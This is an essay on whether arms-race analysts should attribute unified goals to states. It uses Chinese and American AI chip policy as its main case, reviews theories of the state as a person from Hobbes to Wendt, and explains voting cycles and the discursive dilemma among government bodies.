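# Attributing Unified Goals to States in Arms-Race Analysis

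## What it means to say that a state wants something

Writers on arms races often treat a state as a *unitary actor*, a single decision-maker with one consistent set of goals. They observe what various people and organisations in a country do and infer one purpose that belongs to the country as a whole. This inference is the *attribution of unified goals*. For example, *AISN #19*, an August 2023 issue of the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, states that "China has made several efforts to preserve their chip access, including smuggling". It also lists buying chips just under the legal performance limit and investing in the domestic chip industry. The Biden administration had set that limit in its October 2022 export controls, which were an attempt to keep the most advanced AI chips out of Chinese hands.

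Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher who later became a civil servant at the British AI Safety Institute, wrote to the editors that he thought the sentence was false. He could not find any entity called "China" that had done all of these things, let alone for a common purpose. We can test whether this objection is pedantic by putting each possible subject into the sentence in turn.

### Who did what

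The Chinese government did invest in chips. Fortune (2024) reported that the third round of the state's chip fund, known as the Big Fund, had raised 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), with the Ministry of Finance as the largest shareholder. CSIS, a Washington think tank, adds that in March 2023 the government reportedly gave the phone maker Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and two equipment companies central roles in a new chip initiative. So in claims about investment, "China" can be read roughly as "the Chinese government". The reading is only rough because the ministry holds about 17 per cent of the fund, which has 19 shareholders, according to TechNode (2024). The fund also dates from 2014, eight years before the export controls, so preserving access to American chips can be at most part of its purpose.

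Chip smuggling by itself is poor evidence that Chinese officials helped, though some may have. In December 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice announced, in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, that two businessmen were in custody and that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty. The owner and his company had received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China, and the scheme exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, The Standard reported in *US Justice Department accuses two Chinese men of trying to smuggle Nvidia chips*. The transfers are evidence of demand in China, but they don't show who wanted the chips. By the end of October 2026 sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, roughly three times the price a year earlier,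 according to CNA in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. At that price, profit would be enough to motivate a smuggler without instructions from a ministry.

The sentence is partly true of the military. Reuters reporters found in Chinese tender documents that military bodies, state-run AI institutes and universities had bought small batches of the banned chips (The Japan Times, 2024). A later Reuters review, which The Straits Times carried as *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, gives an idea of the scale. (The PLA is the People's Liberation Army, China's military.) Northwestern Polytechnical University, which works on military aircraft and missiles, bought two H200 chips for its management school in October 2026, at 874,700 yuan, and other parts of the university rented time on servers with more. These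 bodies bought from domestic suppliers, the records were public, and Chinese law does not forbid the purchase. "Smuggling" is an offence under American law, committed by whoever exported the chips.

Global Times reports in *China opposes US overstretning national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026) that a reporter asked the foreign ministry about the university's purchase, and the spokesperson Mao Ning replied that she was not aware of it. An outsider cannot tell whether the ministry did not know what a state university had bought or preferred not to discuss it. The two possibilities have different implications for how unified the government is.

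Firms design and buy the chips that fall just under the legal limit. Nvidia, an American company, designed one to fall below the American threshold, and Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent ordered $5 billion worth of it. These four buyers are rivals, and their orders were not a joint effort. Sourbut argued that competition for chips is fiercer within a country than between countries, because a chip that goes to one firm is unavailable to its direct competitors. Google, for example, cares much more about what Microsoft gets than about what Alibaba gets.

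If "China" means the Chinese economy, then "China has made several efforts" is inaccurate, because economies do not make efforts. "People and organisations in China have made several efforts" is accurate, but only because it does not imply that they share a purpose.

The government could still be read as allowing or encouraging all this activity because it expects to take over the results later. Sourbut thought this reading coherent but incomplete. It also needs an assumption about how quickly, how completely and with how much internal agreement a government could seize the AI talent, hardware and models in its territory, and about when it would want to. People's intuitions on this differ widely, and there is little data.

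Even the modest part of that reading, that the government *allows* the purchases, had become doubtful by November 2026. CNA reported that about 600,000 H200 chips were then sitting in Hong Kong because "Beijing" withheld approval for large imports that Chinese technology firms wanted. Whoever withheld approval was not preserving China's chip access, but that does not show that the government is divided. A government that cared more about independence from American suppliers than about having chips this year would also withhold approval, and CNA gives that as the reason. But "Beijing" is shorthand too. The industry ministry and the state planning agency did not answer the reporters' questions, so it is not public which office refuses, or whether another one objected. Meanwhile, according to the Global Times article *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*,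 the foreign ministry was protesting that American export controls harm the legitimate rights of Chinese companies. The refusal and the protest could come from two offices working at cross purposes, or from one government bargaining.

The newsletter's editors accepted the criticism and rewrote the passage. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #19* now identifies Nvidia as the chip's designer and no longer describes "China" as smuggling anything. The editors cut a sentence about the US and China having competed for chips "for years". Oddly, they also cut the reference to investment in the domestic chip industry, the only item on the original list that the Chinese government had plainly undertaken.

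### The case for the shorthand

Several readers thought that Sourbut had gone too far, and their objection had some merit. Naming every office and firm behind each event would make a report far too long. People have spoken of states as persons for centuries, and readers mostly understand that "the US decided" means that some officials prevailed after an argument. One critic conceded, however, that English-speaking readers do this much less readily for "China". Sourbut himself granted that governments are at least somewhat coherent and act with consequences in mind.

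The critics also objected to Sourbut's remark that nations were plainly not meaningful players in AI development. American military and space programmes supplied the early demand for semiconductors. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that now makes most of the world's advanced chips, began when Taiwan's government invited its founder and put up half the money. Firms are also tied to their home countries, where they pay taxes and obey regulators, and in a war the government could deny their products to the enemy. Sourbut answered that he had meant only that governments had so far been passengers, apart from coarse economy-wide interventions. That was defensible in 2023 but is hard to maintain now. American officials have approved H200 sales to Chinese companies, ten of them according to *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* in Financial Express, and Chinese officials reportedly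 ration the same chips and want firms to keep them for training models.

Another critic argued that governments will take over AI development, because whoever builds AI first may be able to crush everyone else, and a government that sees itself losing will copy whatever the winner does. The critic imagined a world without the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, in which General Electric and a few other companies kept tinkering with fission until they could make bombs. In that world, the critic argued, the government would have taken over the work. On this view, the scattered acts of firms and smugglers today are early moves in a race between states, whatever the people involved intend.

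This supplies the premise that the seizure reading lacked, but only as a forecast. Someone who says "China is racing" on these grounds is predicting what a government will do and should give reasons for the prediction, and those reasons would apply to Washington as much as to Beijing. Sourbut also worried that stating a forecast as a present fact helps make it come true by raising distrust. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence on how large that effect is. Still, naming the actor takes only a few words, and his critics did not show that doing so has any other drawback.

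### Terms

Much of the disagreement comes from words that slide into one another.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State | The lasting political body in whose name governments act | The United States, which went on owing its debts when Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden |
| Government | The people and offices that rule at a given time | The Biden administration, which restricted chip exports in 2022 |
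| People | The population that lives under a state | The roughly 1.4 billion inhabitants of China |
| Faction | A group or organ within a state that has its own goals and some power to act on them | A navy that lobbies for ships the finance ministry does not want to pay for |
| National AI programme | Shorthand for all AI work in a country, public and private, whether or not anyone directs it as a whole | The American programme, which takes in OpenAI, Google and military laboratories |
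| Capability | What a rival could do | Missiles that can reach a neighbour's capital |
| Intention | What a rival means to do | A plan to fire them if a border dispute turns violent |
| Threat assessment | A judgement of what a rival can do and is likely to do, made to guide one's own policy | An intelligence estimate of a rival's missile force in five years' time |
| Arms race | A build-up in which each side expands its weapons or military technology at least partly because the other does | British and German battleship building before 1914 |
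| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks | A system that could do the desk work of a chemist, a lawyer and a programmer |
| Decisive strategic advantage | A lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals | A country that alone had nuclear weapons and would use them for conquest |

The "because" in the definition of an arms race matters. Two firms in one city that outbid each other for chips can produce the same rising curve of purchases as a government arming against a foreign rival, but only the government is in an arms race.

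A *security dilemma* is a situation in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. Suppose two neighbouring governments both want only to be left alone. One buys tanks as a precaution. The other sees the tanks but cannot tell why they were bought, and since tanks that defend can also invade, it buys some too. The first government now has what looks like proof that it was right to worry, and buys more. Both end up poorer and in greater danger, though neither meant to attack. If one of them did mean to attack, this would not be a security dilemma, and the other would be right to arm.

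The same cycle can occur with chips. American officials restrict exports to slow China's military use of AI. Fortune suggested that this pressure may be one motive for the larger Big Fund, which an American official can then read as preparation for a contest. Attributing unified goals to a state feeds the cycle, because an observer who attributes every purchase in a country to its government will overestimate the government's build-up. An observer can also make the opposite mistake by taking a directed state programme for ordinary commercial activity, and so underestimate the build-up and prepare too late.

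### Two questions about unity

People who object to sentences like the newsletter's often confuse doubt about whether a government speaks for its people with doubt about whether the government itself has one purpose.

American chip policy has examples of both. The Biden administration wanted chip factories on American soil, and Congress had set aside $52 billion for the industry. But when TSMC proposed to bring in Taiwanese workers to get its delayed Arizona factory running, the union there petitioned lawmakers to deny them visas, as the Center for AI Safety recounted in the same newsletter. That is a gap between a government and some of its people. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced its arrests over smuggled H100 and H200 chips just as President Trump was saying that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, with a 25 per cent cut for the government. Axios pointed out the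 coincidence in *DOJ* (2025). This suggests a gap inside the government, though a narrower one than it first appears, since officials who want licensed sales have good reason to prosecute unlicensed ones. But the prosecutors also called the smuggling network a threat to national security because of the technology it passed on, which is harder to reconcile with selling the same chip.

Whether a government represents its people and whether it has a single purpose are separate questions. A dictator who ignores his people may run a government with a single purpose, and an elected coalition may pursue conflicting goals because it represents its voters faithfully. So even if ordinary Chinese people do not want an arms race, that does not rebut a threat assessment. China's lack of competitive elections also does not show that its ministries, firms and generals agree, since that would take evidence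 about those bodies themselves.

### Why the answer matters for policy

Suppose American officials see Chinese purchases of AI chips rise steeply. If a single-minded government is racing, the officials can try to match it, deter it, or negotiate with its leaders, who can carry out what they sign. If the government is divided, the same pressure may give an argument to the faction that wants to race, and an agreement signed by one part of the government may not bind the others. If the buyers are firms competing for customers, the purchases are weak evidence of hostile intent, and a military build-up in response might well create a threat where there was none.

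The choice of policy instrument also depends on who is seeking the computing power. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies to obtain a licence, as Singh reports in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*. Such a rule makes sense if companies are seeking the computing power, or if what they obtain ends up with the government. It would do much less about a university that buys two chips from a domestic reseller.

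The H200 chip shows how attributing a want to the wrong subject can mislead a negotiator. In January 2026, after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, American officials stopped presuming that they would refuse export licences for the chip and began judging applications case by case. A licence was worth a great deal to Alibaba or ByteDance but apparently much less to the Chinese officials who then kept most of the chips waiting in Hong Kong, though those officials may have been feigning some of their reluctance. An American negotiator who started from "China wants these chips" would have overestimated what the Chinese government would give in return for them.

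## How the state came to be treated as a person with a will

An English speaker can say "China wants these chips" without deciding whether "China" means the people, the government or the state. In seventeenth-century England, king and Parliament each claimed to act for the whole country and went to war over it, so writers had to make such distinctions. In *The sovereign state*, the historian Quentin Skinner traced how writers in English used the word "state" from these disputes to the present, and concluded that it has never had one agreed meaning.

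### The prince, the people and Hobbes's third person

Renaissance advice books, the best known of which is Machiavelli's *The Prince*, told princes how to maintain their "state", meaning their own status or standing. Legal theorists then argued that a ruler could not keep his standing unless he kept the body politic safe and healthy, and some of them began to use "the state" to mean that body instead of the ruler's standing.

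Skinner calls the oldest view of the state as a body the absolutist theory. Its defenders compared the people to a torso that cannot act without a head. The English lawyer John Hayward wrote in 1603 that a people without a ruler is "a heedless and headless multitude". If that is right, the king's will is the only one, so it is easy to find out what a state wants.

Critics accepted that the people form a body but denied that it needs a royal head. They pointed to Venice and Switzerland, where communities governed themselves. Henry Parker argued in 1642, the year the English Civil War began, that a king is greater than any one of his subjects but less than all of them together. He held that this whole body is the state, and on this populist theory a king can act against the state's will.

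Thomas Hobbes rejected both theories in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that before there is a government, there is no body of the people, only a crowd of individuals who are each other's enemies. These individuals agree with one another to let one man or one assembly act in their name. Each of them thereby owns the representative's actions as if they were his own. Because they now have a common representative, "a Multitude of men, are made One Person". The representative is the sovereign, and the person he represents is the state. The state outlives its sovereigns and subjects, and it still owes its debts after they die.

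Hobbes's subjects have to agree only on who decides, because their unity comes entirely from the representative. Where the representative is an assembly, Hobbes counted the voice of the majority as the voice of all. But if a king and two houses of parliament share supreme power and none of them can overrule the others, he wrote, the result is "not one independent commonwealth, but three independent factions". An analyst who treats a rival state as a person in Hobbes's sense therefore has to find out whether somebody in that country can settle disputes.

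In *Reply to Critics*, the contemporary political theorist Sean Fleming keeps Hobbes's account of personhood and representation but drops the condition that a state have a single locus of authority. This works well for debts, which bind the United States even when its president and Congress agree about little else. It also means that a state can count as one person when it owes money without having a single goal in other matters.

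Arms-race analysts also got an image from Hobbes. He described "kings and persons of sovereign authority", meaning particular men and assemblies, as standing like gladiators, with their weapons pointing and their eyes fixed on one another. Later writers replaced these rulers with whole countries.

### Moral persons at war

Hobbes's theory had little immediate effect in England, but lawyers on the Continent developed it. Samuel Pufendorf wrote in 1672 that a state exists "like one Person, endued with Understanding and Will", whose acts are distinct from those of its private members. In his 1758 treatise on the law of nations, Emer de Vattel called states "moral persons" who live together in a natural society. A moral person was an entity that people create by agreement and that can have rights and duties. Both men added that such a person needs a government to act for it. The lawyers had a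 practical reason to treat the state as a person, since a promise made by a king alone might lapse at his death.

Writers who held this theory disagreed about who the enemy is in a war. Vattel reasoned that a sovereign acts in the name of the whole nation, so when he declares war, all his subjects become enemies of all the other side's subjects. Vattel still wanted armies to spare those who did not fight. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who also thought of the state as a moral person, drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Social Contract* four years later. He wrote that war is a relation between states, and that individuals are enemies only by accident, as soldiers. He thought it sometimes possible to kill a state without killing any of its members, by breaking the bond between them.

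Rousseau also trusted the government that acts for the state less than Vattel did. He held that an official has a private will, a will he shares with his fellow officials, and the general will of the people he is supposed to serve. He thought that in practice the private will is the strongest and the general will the weakest. This is close to what political scientists now call *bureaucratic politics*, the view that policy results from bargaining among officials and organisations with different interests.

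French revolutionaries used the populist theory to raise armies. The Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 placed sovereignty in the nation, which implied that the state's wars belonged to the people too. In August 1793 the revolutionary parliament decreed that young men would fight, married men would forge weapons, women would sew tents, children would make bandages, and old men would go to the public squares to preach hatred of kings. France's enemies now had better grounds than before for treating the acts of ordinary French people as acts of the French state. But the decree demanded more unity than France had. Peasants in the Vendée, in western France, had been in armed revolt since March of that year, partly against an earlier call for recruits.

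National unity in later wars was often just as temporary. In August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II told the German parliament, the Reichstag, that he no longer knew any parties, only Germans, and the Social Democrats, the main opposition party, voted for the war loans. By 1917 the party had split over the war, and a majority of the Reichstag had called for a peace without annexations.

### Two world wars against Germany

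When Woodrow Wilson asked Congress to enter the First World War on 2 April 1917, he said, "We have no quarrel with the German people." He said their government had gone to war without their knowledge or approval, as governments did in the days when rulers consulted nobody. But he asked Congress to recognise that Germany's government was making war on "the government and people of the United States". Wilson thus treated the American people and their government as united, but separated the German people from theirs. He attributed the difference to self-government, which he thought made a nation unlikely to plot against its neighbours.

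Wilson had separated the Germans from their rulers, but he still treated the rulers as a single actor. In April 1917 he did not mention that they had disagreed about the policy that brought the United States into the war, the sinking of merchant ships without warning. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had resisted the policy but gave way that January, when the Kaiser sided with the heads of the army and navy.

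Nine months later, Wilson did distinguish between factions within the German government. In his Fourteen Points speech in January 1918, he asked whether Germany's negotiators with the Russians at Brest-Litovsk spoke for the Reichstag majority or for "the military party". The question was sensible because the generals might not have honored terms that civilians accepted. But Wilson probably overstated the division. When the generals' harsh treaty with Russia came before the Reichstag in March, most of the parties that had called for peace without annexations either voted for the treaty or abstained.

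The German people gained little from Wilson's distinction between them and their government when peace was settled in 1919. The Kaiser had fled and a republic had replaced his government, but the victors demanded reparations from the German state, which in Hobbes's terms was still the same person, and German taxpayers had to pay them.

At the start of the next war, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, distinguished the German people from their government, as Wilson had. He told Germans by radio in September 1939 that Britain was fighting a tyrannous regime and bore no bitterness towards them. Sir Robert Vansittart, the government's chief diplomatic adviser, disagreed in public. In radio talks published in 1941 as *Black Record*, he argued that Nazism was only the latest form of a German aggressiveness that went back many centuries. He allowed that decent Germans existed but said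 there had always been too few of them to matter.

Vansittart could point to the millions of Germans who served Hitler willingly, and his critics, including the publisher Victor Gollancz and George Bell, the Bishop of Chichester, to the Germans whom Hitler had put in concentration camps. The critics had the stronger argument on at least one point, because a national character that lasts for centuries cannot explain why the German government was so much more aggressive in 1939 than in 1925, when it signed a treaty at Locarno accepting its border with France.

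Joseph Stalin stated the other view most clearly when he told the Red Army in February 1942 that Hitlers come and go, but the German people and the German state remain. In March 1943 Bell pressed the British government in the House of Lords to distinguish between the Nazis and the Germans. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Simon, replied that the government agreed with Stalin. The Allies would destroy the "Hitlerite State", but that did not mean destroying the whole German people.

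By then Franklin Roosevelt had announced, at Casablanca in January 1943, that the Allies would accept only unconditional surrender. He still drew Wilson's distinction, explaining at the same press conference that he meant to destroy the philosophies of conquest in the enemy countries, not their populations. But his demand ruled out bargaining with factions. German officers who wanted to overthrow Hitler could no longer tell their colleagues that a new government would get better terms, and historians still disagree about how much this hurt them. Roosevelt accepted this drawback because he wanted to reassure Stalin that the Western Allies would not make a separate peace, and to avoid a repeat of 1918, when Germany's generals left civilians to sign the armistice and afterwards claimed that the civilians had betrayed them.

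An outsider can therefore know that a rival government has factions and still decide to deal with it as a whole. The Allies departed from that decision in Italy. After the king dismissed Mussolini in July 1943, they negotiated an armistice with the new prime minister, Marshal Badoglio.

### Whether there was one great shift

Conscription and war industry involved far more of the population in what governments did. This partly supports a simple story about these episodes, in which wars were quarrels between princes until mass nationalism fused people and state, and Wilson was one of the last to keep the two apart. But as a history of how people speak about states, the story is wrong about both the period before mass nationalism and the period after Wilson.

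Long before mass nationalism, Thucydides made "the Athenians" and "the Lacedaemonians" the actors in his history of the war between Athens and Sparta, hardly distinguishing a people from its state. American leaders still distinguished a people from its government after Wilson, though not always. Congress had declared a state of war with "the Imperial German Government" in 1917, and in December 1941 it used almost the same words about "the Government of Germany". Roosevelt reassured the enemy populations at Casablanca, but a year and a half later, in August 1944, he complained to his secretary of war that too many people blamed only a few Nazi leaders, when the whole German nation had taken part in a "lawless conspiracy". In 1946 the judges at Nuremberg, who had to punish particular people, wrote that crimes against international law "are committed by men, not by abstract entities".

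The distinction between a government and its people appeared again in 2026. On 28 February Donald Trump announced "major combat operations in Iran" in a video address. He said that Iran had continued to develop its nuclear programme and planned to build missiles that could reach the United States, and he called on Iranians to take over their government, Fortune reported in *Trump urges Iranians to ‘take over your government’* (2026). The address thus treated Iran as a single planner in one part and as a people with a separate government in another. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called on "all segments" of the population to throw off tyranny, as he had during the twelve-day war of June 2025, according to the Romanian outlet HotNews.ro in *Premierul israelian le cere iranienilor „să înlăture jugul tiraniei”*. An Israeli military spokesman, Effie Defrin, told Iranians in Persian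 that the offensive was "solely targeting the regime", i24NEWS reported in *2,500 years cannot be erased by 47 years of terror*.

Defrin treats the "regime" as a single actor, just as Wilson treated the German government in April 1917. Trump went further by separating those who serve the government from its leaders. In a transcript from the Miller Center, a research institute at the University of Virginia, he offers the Revolutionary Guard, the armed forces and the police complete immunity if they lay down their weapons, and certain death if they do not. This offer makes sense only if those who serve a government may want something different from those who lead it.

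None of this reveals much about what American or Israeli planners believed. An appeal to the enemy's people or soldiers is easy to make, and a wartime leader has reason to make one even if he expects nobody to answer. The speakers seem to have chosen whether to speak of the people, the regime or the whole country according to their purpose at the time. A leader separates the people from the regime to encourage a revolt and treats them as one to justify a hard peace. An arms-race analyst who adopts the vocabulary of such a speech may also adopt its purpose.

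### From legal fiction to simplifying assumption

While politicians went on speaking in both ways, English theorists were abandoning the idea that the state is a person. In 1765 the jurist William Blackstone had defined a state as many individuals "intending to act together as one man". Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, replied in 1776 that "the season of Fiction is now over" and that lawyers should reason from facts about real individuals. His follower John Austin wrote in 1832 that "the state" simply means the person or persons who hold supreme power in an independent society.

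In 1899 the philosopher Bernard Bosanquet tried to revive the idea of the state as a person, in a much stronger form than Hobbes's. He claimed that the state has a real will of its own, which consists of what its citizens would want if they were completely rational. No one could test this claim by observing what citizens actually wanted. L. T. Hobhouse answered in 1918 that the state is only a name for a governmental organisation, and Skinner finds that most writers now take this view for granted.

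Skinner regrets Austin's usage, chiefly because of public debt. When a government borrows heavily, the people may be unable to repay, and the debt remains after the government falls, so he thinks only the state, as a lasting person, can be the debtor. That is a good argument about obligations, but for judging a rival's intentions, Austin's usage has the advantage of referring to people whose aims one can investigate. Its drawback is that one can easily move from "the minister wants" to "the state wants" without asking whether the minister had the authority to decide.

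After 1945 the American scholars known as realists, who explain world politics mainly by the pursuit of power and security, put the single-minded state at the centre of their theories. Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist, acknowledged in *Politics Among Nations* (1948) that a nation is an abstraction and that only the individuals who belong to it can be observed. A nation's foreign policy, he wrote, is that of the particular people who act for it. In a later edition he recommended that students imagine themselves as a statesman facing a given problem and ask what a rational person would do. He compared the resulting theory to a painted portrait, which is meant to bring out something that a photograph would not show.

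In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz assumed that states are unitary actors that at a minimum want to survive, and he called the assumption about survival a radical simplification. He argued that economists do the same when they treat a company as a single maximiser of profit. They know it is full of people with other aims, but they want to explain markets rather than the company. Waltz likewise wanted to explain why states in general tend to balance against the strongest among them. He warned that his theory did not explain the policies of particular states, which would require knowing how those states work internally.

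The warning matters for the study of arms races. Waltz assumed that states are unitary actors to support general statements such as "States that feel threatened tend to arm." The fact that he found the assumption useful does not justify a claim about one government at one time, such as "China is buying chips because it plans to overtake the American military."

Arnold Wolfers, a Swiss-born scholar in the United States, examined the assumption that a state acts like a person with a will in his 1959 essay "The Actors in International Politics", a decade before Graham Allison set out his competing models of how governments decide. Wolfers compared the conventional picture to a billiard table, on which each state is a closed, hard ball that touches the others only from outside. He objected that a state's behaviour is just the combined behaviour of the people organised in it, and that other bodies,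 such as the Vatican or a large oil company, sometimes affect events too. He was equally critical of writers who looked only into the minds of individuals, because people in office act for their state, and their private wishes may tell us little about what they will do in that role.

Wolfers also offered a rough guide to when the billiard-ball model is adequate. If a house is on fire, an observer who knows nothing about the characters of the people inside can predict that almost all of them will run for the exits. If the house is merely too warm, some will open a window and others will stay where they are, so the observer has to know who they are. By this guide, the unitary assumption should be safest when a threat is extreme and there is only one way to escape it. Most arms races are more like the overheated house, because officials can disagree about how serious the threat is and what to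 do about it. Even under extreme threat, people within a government may disagree about how to escape it.

### Wendt's claim that states really are persons

The American theorist Alexander Wendt (2004), in *The state as person in international theory*, thought that his colleagues had conceded too much by treating the person of the state as a useful fiction. He asked why a mere fiction would be so useful, and why no more exact concept had replaced it. Philosophers of science similarly argue that it would be a miracle if theories that mention atoms worked so well and there were no atoms. Wendt applied this reasoning to states and concluded that the person of the state is real.

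Wendt then argued against the alternative view that a state's intention is just the sum of its members' intentions. In the most careful version of this view, a group intends something when its members intend it and each knows that the others do. Wendt replied that a group can intend what none of its members intends, for instance when they go along with a policy to avoid a conflict or because a voting rule requires it. An intention can also survive a change of membership. He suggested that the American invasion of Iraq depended relatively little on which particular Americans intended it. An individual also cannot intend a war as his own act, because he cannot wage one alone.

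Wendt proposed that a state's intentions *supervene*, as philosophers put it, on those of its members, rather than being their sum. If the members of two states had exactly the same intentions, the two states would have the same intentions. But different combinations of individual intentions can also produce the same state intention. The state's purpose therefore depends entirely on people without being the purpose of any particular people. Many philosophers describe the relation between mind and brain in this way.

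Wendt limited his claim that states are persons. He thought states have purposes because they have a central authority that can bind their members, which he believed the European Union lacked. He considered them not quite organisms, since citizens can outlive their state, and compared them to beehives instead. He also held that states cannot be conscious if everything is ultimately physical. He wondered whether the fear attributed to states in a security dilemma might be only a convenient way to describe the fears of many individuals.

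Even if Wendt is right, his argument is of limited help to an arms-race analyst. If many combinations of individual intentions can produce the same state policy, then the policy does not reveal whether officials agreed on it, bargained over it or merely obeyed. The analyst needs to know this to predict what happens when a minister loses office or a rival makes an offer. The usefulness of treating a state as having intentions also has to be shown case by case. Wendt borrowed a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, under which a system has intentions if assuming that it does lets one predict its behaviour reliably and in great detail. Some governments might pass this test on nuclear deterrence but fail it on computer chips.

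Katharina Höne (2014), in *The State-as-Person in International Relations Theory*, accepted that the idea is valuable, and perhaps even necessary, for understanding world politics, but she explained its usefulness differently. She argued that the state is a real social structure, which people understand through the metaphor of a person, and that this metaphor highlights some parts of the structure and hides others. In her view, only human beings act, alone or in groups. Her account explains why the idea is so common at least as well as Wendt's does, but it doesn't by itself explain why predictions based on the idea should come true.

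Scholars may not need to settle the matter. A later article argued that states might even be conscious. *Awkward States* (2022), an essay on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, found the argument fairly convincing but predicted that it would change nobody's research, because scholars who treat states as persons had managed without it and those who object mostly do so for other reasons.

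Iver Neumann objected to comparing states with living things, as the title of his 2004 paper, *Beware of organicism*, suggests. Wendt reports that Neumann called him a "dated Durkheimian", after the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, and argued that such comparisons give finished entities priority over the relations that produce them. Wendt answered that an organism has to maintain a boundary with its surroundings, so the comparison draws attention to how states do the same. This meets the objection in principle, but analysts often draw the boundary in the wrong place, for example by counting a private company's purchases as the government's.

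Peter Lomas (2005), in *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics*, raised a more practical doubt about whether any state is ever the perfect corporate agent that Wendt's theory calls for. He added that such a state would be morally suspect. The moral point has some force, since the surest way to give millions of people one purpose is to silence those who have another. However, it does not bear on whether states have purposes, because a state can be morally suspect and still be an agent.

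In his scathing reply, *How not to argue against state personhood* (2005), Wendt allowed that states may not be persons, but said that Lomas had ignored his central points and apparently not read the relevant literature. He wrote that the ability to explain important patterns in world politics, such as balancing, was at stake. But balancing is a pattern across many states and decades, whereas Lomas doubted whether a given state ever acts as one. Wendt could therefore be right about balancing even if Lomas's doubt is justified in a particular case, such as Berlin in January 1917.

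## How many decision-makers produce one policy, or fail to

The Kaiser's decision in January 1917 gave Germany a single policy on merchant ships, although its leaders still disagreed. In many governments, nobody can end an argument this way, or the person who could is too busy. Their actions then depend on how officials combine their views, and a government can be inconsistent even when each of its officials is consistent.

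### Three bodies that vote in a circle

Suppose three bodies in an invented country make AI policy together and have three options. *Race* means spending heavily to build AGI before a foreign rival does. *Diffuse* means spreading existing AI through factories, hospitals and offices. *Regulate* means making developers slow down until their systems pass safety tests.

The security organ wants to race, but it would rather regulate than let a sensitive technology spread to everyone. The economic ministry wants to diffuse the technology and likes regulation least because it thinks rules would hold back growth. The regulator wants to regulate and fears a race most. For now, each body counts as a single decision-maker.

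| Body | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security organ | Race | Regulate | Diffuse |
| Economic ministry | Diffuse | Race | Regulate |
| Regulator | Regulate | Diffuse | Race |

The bodies compare two policies at a time and decide by majority. Race beats regulate because the security organ and the economic ministry prefer it. Regulate beats diffuse with the votes of the security organ and the regulator. Diffuse beats race because the economic ministry and the regulator prefer it, whereas a person who preferred race to regulate and regulate to diffuse would also prefer race to diffuse. Whichever policy the government adopts, two of the three bodies would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785.

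In a cycle, the order of the votes can decide the policy. If the government first compares regulate with diffuse and then puts the winner against race, it ends up racing. If it starts with race against regulate, it ends up diffusing. A foreign analyst who saw the first result one year and the second the next would probably conclude that the government had changed its mind or had been lying, even though only the order of the votes had changed.

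Officials who anticipate this may vote against their own first choice. When "race" comes last in the order, the regulator knows that "regulate" would lose to it in the final vote. So it votes for "diffuse" over "regulate" in the first round, and "diffuse" then beats "race". To the foreign analyst, the regulator now appears to oppose regulation.

Most disagreements do not produce cycles. If each of the three bodies were equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, only 1 combination in 18 would produce one, though the proportion rises with more voters and more options. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that cycles cannot occur if everyone arranges the options along the same line and likes an option less the farther it lies from their favourite. If the security organ ranked diffuse above regulate, all three bodies' rankings would fit a line that runs from race through diffuse to regulate.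 Diffuse would then beat both of the others, and an analyst could safely treat the divided government as one actor that wants to diffuse. Disputes about how much to spend often fit such a line, but those that mix speed, secrecy and safety may not.

The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule removes the danger completely. He considered rules that turn any set of members' rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. He also required that the group prefer one option to another whenever every member does, and that its choice between two options depend only on how the members rank those two. The only rules that meet all these conditions make one member a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

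A government can get around Arrow's theorem by giving up one of the theorem's demands. For example, it could award two points for a first choice and one for a second, which always gives a consistent ranking. But then moving diffuse up or down in one person's ranking can change the order of race and regulate. In the invented country, this method produces a tie, with three points for each policy. Arrow's theorem rules out a guarantee of coherence, but it does not show that governments are usually incoherent. An analyst who cites it as proof that a rival "cannot" have a goal is misusing it.

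### Accepting the reasons and rejecting the conclusion

The same three bodies can also contradict themselves when they share a goal and disagree only about facts. Suppose they all agree that the country should race if and only if AGI is near and would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. The economic ministry thinks AGI is near but will merely make everyone richer. The regulator thinks AGI would be decisive but is decades away.

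| Body | AGI is near | AGI would be decisive | Therefore race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security organ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Economic ministry | Yes | No | No |
| Regulator | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each body reasons correctly, but a person who held the majority's opinions would accept both reasons for racing, accept that they are sufficient, and still refuse to race. Legal scholars had noticed the same problem in courts with several judges. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call the general problem the *discursive dilemma*. They proved in 2002 that no rule for combining members' opinions can always avoid it if the rule accepts any consistent set of opinions from each member, gives all members equal influence, and settles every proposition in the same way.

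The dilemma can mislead anyone who assesses threats from documents. An analyst who obtained two genuine papers, one in which this government concludes that AGI is near and another in which it concludes that AGI would be decisive, would naturally but wrongly infer that the government plans to race. An analyst who saw only the decision not to race might wrongly infer that the government thinks AGI is far off or unimportant.

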